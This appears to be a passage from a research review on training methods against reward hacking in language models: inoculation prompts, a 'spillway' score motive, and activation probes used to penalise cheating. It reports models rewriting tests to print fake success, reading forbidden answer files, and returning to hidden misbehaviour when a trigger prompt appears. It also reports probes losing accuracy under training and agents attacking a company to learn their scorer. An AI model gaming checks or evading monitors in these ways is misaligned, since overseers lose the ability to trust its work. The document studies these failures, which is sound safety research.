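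In MacDiarmid's experiments, this method reduced the wider misalignment by 75 to 90 percent, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. *Shallow Beliefs* reproduces the benefit in Llama 3.3 70B, using 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat cheated almost every time. Those trained with a prompt saying that reward hacking counted as aligned behavior were about as well behaved elsewhere as models that had never learned to cheat.

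Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit from inoculation prompts. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with six prompts, and runs with inoculation prompts showed the highest misalignment on two of the tests. However, they also penalized the model for drifting from its starting point, and their later runs suggested that this penalty itself reduces misalignment, so there may have been little left for the prompts to prevent.

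Inoculation can also interfere with learning real skills. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compared several remedies in a small Qwen model that earlier finetuning had primed to cheat. All of them brought cheating below 20 percent. Inoculation worked faster than penalties but reduced genuine success early in training, and the model only partly recovered. Penalizing detected cheating let genuine success keep improving. Removing cheating examples from the earlier finetuning data kept cheating near zero and genuine success at about 0.78. Penalties and filters both require a way to recognize cheating, which a developer may not have for unfamiliar tricks.

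If permission weakens the association between cheating and disobedience, a prohibition should strengthen it. Yudelson and Ivanov tested this by telling their models, partway through training, never to reward hack. Reward and cheating dropped briefly and then recovered, and the models never mentioned the instruction in the transcripts the researchers read. Cheating on one outside test rose slightly, while broad misalignment stayed near zero. This doesn't refute the argument about conflicts, because a model that ignores an instruction may not notice that it is disobeying. Testing the same models with contrastive documents would show whether their reward-seeking grew anyway.

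### Misbehavior tied to a context

A model that behaves well without a prompt permitting misbehavior may have learned to misbehave only when that prompt is present. Dubiński and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1 on confidently wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When they asked the finetuned model unrelated questions with the same prompt, 21.6 percent of its answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, compared with 11.6 percent if GPT-4.1 had written them.

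The cues that bring misbehavior back can be hard to predict. In another experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched facts about Hitler's life. Without inoculation, the models gave their name as Hitler 31 percent of the time in the format used for those answers. Models trained with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost never did so without a prompt, but nearly always did when given that prompt again. Telling them never to adopt unexpected characters also made them give the name at substantial rates.

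These experiments used supervised finetuning. Dubiński and colleagues argue that inoculation may work better in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own answers and usually reasons before giving them. They trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on another model's wrong answers, and adding the reasoning behind those answers to the training data reduced misalignment under the original prompt from 18.4 to 3.1 percent. They have not tested full reinforcement learning.

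*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* examines seven setups and argues that researchers can also misread successful results when the intervention itself makes training and testing differ. A model that always saw a particular sentence in training may behave differently without it, whatever the sentence said. Adding an irrelevant sentence during training and removing it for the test would show how much of the improvement comes from this change alone.

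A model trained with visible scores and inoculated with "only passing the tests matters here" could still cheat, but only when a prompt mentions tests. This is an inference from Dubiński's results, but a developer can easily check it by adding mentions of tests, grades and rewards to the evaluation prompts.

### A spillway for reward-seeking

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* assumes that flawed graders may teach a model some motive for cheating, and proposes that developers choose that motive in advance. The chosen motive is a desire to score well on the current task, by whatever scoring rule the developer describes. The name comes from the channels that carry excess water safely past a dam. In Redwood's earlier terms, developers would deliberately build a reward-on-the-episode seeker that believes what they tell it about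 its score.

Developers can satisfy the model's desire for a high score without giving anything up. During training, the score depends on the tests, so the model may hardcode the medians if it can't pass honestly. In deployment, the developer truthfully tells the model that it will get the maximum score whatever it does. It then gains nothing by hardcoding, so what it writes depends on its other motives. Redwood doesn't want the score the model cares about to be a number in a database, because the developer's word should be enough to satisfy it. Redwood compares the score to a grade. A student can take pride in work that met the teacher's criteria even if the teacher recorded the wrong mark.

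A model this easily satisfied would have less to gain from seizing power than one with ambitious goals. It would also have less reason to hide its motive, which would help developers find flaws in their graders. It could explain its cheating accurately, whereas current models sometimes rationalize their cheating as what the user wanted.

Redwood also describes several risks. Talking about scores may make a model cheat earlier and more often. The desire for score may crowd out better motives, since it is enough to do well on every training task, including tasks meant to teach good values. A model that has learned to work hard for a score may stop trying once the score is guaranteed. Promising full marks won't stop cheating that has become a reflex, because the model isn't doing it to get a higher score.

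Whether a spillway is sensible depends largely on what ordinary training would produce. If Turner is right that reinforcement learning won't spontaneously create a reward optimizer, a spillway risks creating the problem it is meant to contain. If training on flawed graders produces reward-seeking anyway, a spillway would let the developer design the form it takes instead of leaving that to chance.

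*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* describes a first experiment with Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers trained the model on documents about PRISM-4, a fictional AI with a spillway motivation. They then finetuned it on examples, drawn from 200 problems, of PRISM-4 cheating because its desire for score is unsatisfied. Next, they used reinforcement learning on 93 coding problems, each with a faulty test that correct programs fail, and told the model in every prompt that the desire was unsatisfied. Finally, they evaluated it on ten new problems with a prompt saying that the desire was satisfied.

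| Training | Cheating in the final test |
|---|---|
| Spillway, with documents and examples | about 10% |
| Spillway, with documents only | about 100% |
| Best general inoculation prompt | about 50% |
| Inoculation prompt naming the exact cheat | about 0% |

The comparison is biased toward the spillway because the inoculated models had no preliminary training. The spillway examples showed the same trick that reinforcement learning later rewarded, so the model was already cheating about 40 percent of the time when unsatisfied. Reinforcement learning then had less cheating to teach, and the researchers found that models taught less cheating tended to cheat less in the final test. This may also be why the prompt naming the exact cheat did so well, though a developer who knows the exact cheat could usually just detect and penalize it.

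It is also doubtful that the model acquired the intended motive. When unsatisfied, it cheats even on simple tasks with correct tests, where a model that wanted the score would have no need to cheat because an honest answer would get full marks. It may have learned only to cheat when it sees the word "unsatisfied", which would make the word a trigger like those Dubiński and colleagues found. Researchers could check by telling the model that its score will be 0 whatever it does. It would then have no reason to cheat if it wanted the score, but might continue if it had learned the trigger.

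The failure with documents alone is less surprising because *Shallow Beliefs* found that documents were less reliable at overriding old associations than at creating new ones. Redwood hopes to replace existing associations between cheating and worse motives, which looks like the harder case.

### Training with concept and probe scores

A developer can also leave the prompts unchanged and adjust the training updates with a signal from inside the model. In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models on programming problems and let them overwrite the function that runs the tests. The models never saw the tests or their scores. They first tried to rewrite the tests and failed, because their solutions couldn't pass even the replacement tests. They then attempted honest solutions, and when these rarely succeeded, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing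 them with a line that prints a success message.

Wu and Tang built a "shortcut" direction by subtracting the activations for honest sentences from those for matching sentences about taking a shortcut. They used it to reduce the reward before the training program computed advantages. If $z$ is how far an answer lies above its group's average along the direction, in standard deviations, the more successful version replaces the reward $r$ with

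$$r' = r\left(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\right) \quad \text{when } z > 0$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A successful hack earns 3.5. At $z = 1$, it keeps about 0.94 if $\alpha$ is 1 but drops to about −1.6 if $\alpha$ is 2. At the higher setting, every answer above the average loses all its reward or worse. This probably explains why the cheating rate of Phi-4-mini, one of the two models, fell from 84.0 to 24.9 percent when Wu and Tang raised $\alpha$ from 1 to 2. Without any intervention, it was 99.9 percent. In Llama-3.2-3B, the method cut cheating from 78.9 to 15.1 percent.

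Shortcut scores tracked cheating much more closely than scores for deception or awareness of evaluation. Wu and Tang conclude that these models represent cheating mainly as opportunistic shortcut-taking. But their shortcut sentences include lines such as "so I can maximize my score by closing without fixing". The shortcut direction may therefore partly represent gaming a metric, which is close to what researchers studying reward-seeking would want to measure.

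Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, used a probe in a similar way. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to combine numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave a range containing the target, and a file that the model was told not to read gave the exact number. Under ordinary training, the share of attempts in which the model read the file rose from about 15 to 100 percent within ten updates. When the researchers subtracted a probe's score for forbidden actions from the reward, reading the file almost stopped and honest success reached 96 to 98 percent. The effect carried over to chess puzzles with a forbidden solution file. Models trained with the probe penalty opened that file in at most 0.4 percent of cases, compared with 30 percent for the untrained model.

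How the probe enters training determines whether it remains useful for monitoring. If $c_\theta(y)$ is the probe's score for answer $y$, the gradient of its average has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\left[c_\theta(y)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[c_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta\, c_\theta(y)\right]$$

When training lowers the probe's score, the first part reduces the probability of answers that set off the probe. The second part changes the activations so that the same answer sets it off less. When Fel and colleagues included the second part, the original probe's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy on forbidden and permitted actions) fell from 0.98 to 0.57, where guessing would give 0.5. Without the second part, accuracy stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. The cheating stopped in both cases, so behavior alone wouldn't have shown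 that the probe had failed.

A newly trained probe reached an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.98 in every case, so the information was still present. But retraining a probe requires labeled examples. Researchers can use logs to label whether a model opened a file, but nobody has comparable labels for whether it acted for the sake of its score.

The honest success rate also needs careful interpretation, because the target was always the lowest number in the range and a model could score perfectly by learning this pattern. Fel and colleagues count that as honest, since no rule forbids it. The probe discouraged one way of learning what the checker rewarded, but the model could still learn it from the pattern in the targets.

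### Hiding or showing the score

"Hiding the score" can mean withholding the number, withholding the grading rule, or keeping the model from altering the grader. The last has the clearest experimental support. When Wu and Tang trained the same two models without access to the test function and gave them access afterwards, the models rewrote the tests in only 2.5 and 1.9 percent of cases. Phi-4-mini also solved 15.2 percent of the problems honestly, compared with 12.0 percent for the version trained with access and the best penalty.

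*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes the opposite approach and tells the model which evaluation applies. Training uses different evaluators in different episodes, so the model must use the description to score well. In deployment, the developer would describe an evaluation too expensive to carry out, such as a person spending 100,000 hours on a review, and hope that the model works to that standard. Two small experiments offer initial evidence that these descriptions can shift behavior. If the method works, though, it produces a model whose actions depend on what it believes about its grader, which is how Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking.

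Redwood favors openness, arguing that a model is easier to redirect if it trusts descriptions of its scoring. It suggests reserving a section of the prompt for statements that are literally true, because many training tasks mislead the model about its situation. The table compares these arguments with the experimental evidence.

| Consideration | Speaks for | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained without access to their tests rarely rewrite them later. | Removing access | Experiment, in two small models |
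| o3 cheated far more on tasks where it could read the scoring function. | Hiding the rule | Experiment, but the tasks also differed in difficulty |
| A model that can read the rule notices when it conflicts with the request, so training reinforces knowingly siding with the grader. | Hiding the rule | Argument |
| Training can't teach a model to respond to a number it never sees. | Hiding the number | Argument |
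| Models trained with earlier attempts in view make better use of second and third tries. | Showing feedback | Experiment, but written reflections may matter more than scores |
| Africa and Ting's models learned to inflate their grades without seeing a reward. | Neither, since hiding the number isn't enough | Experiment |
| Agents that didn't know how their scorer worked attacked another company to find out. | Showing the rule | One incident, with no comparison group |
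| Developers can redirect or satisfy a model that trusts what they say about its score. | Showing the rule | Argument, with early results from spillway training |

Arguments about whether to show models the grading rule conflict partly because they assume different graders. If the tests check exactly what the user asked for, printing them reveals no conflict with the request and spares the model from guessing. But printing tests that contain a mistake shows the model where the mistake is. The five-arm experiment proposed earlier varies only the number, so it can't test whether the effect of showing the rule depends on the grader. That would require four more arms, one for each combination of a shown or hidden rule and a sound or flawed grader. If showing the rule increases reward-seeking only when the grader is flawed, developers could safely show the criteria they have checked carefully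 and withhold the rest.
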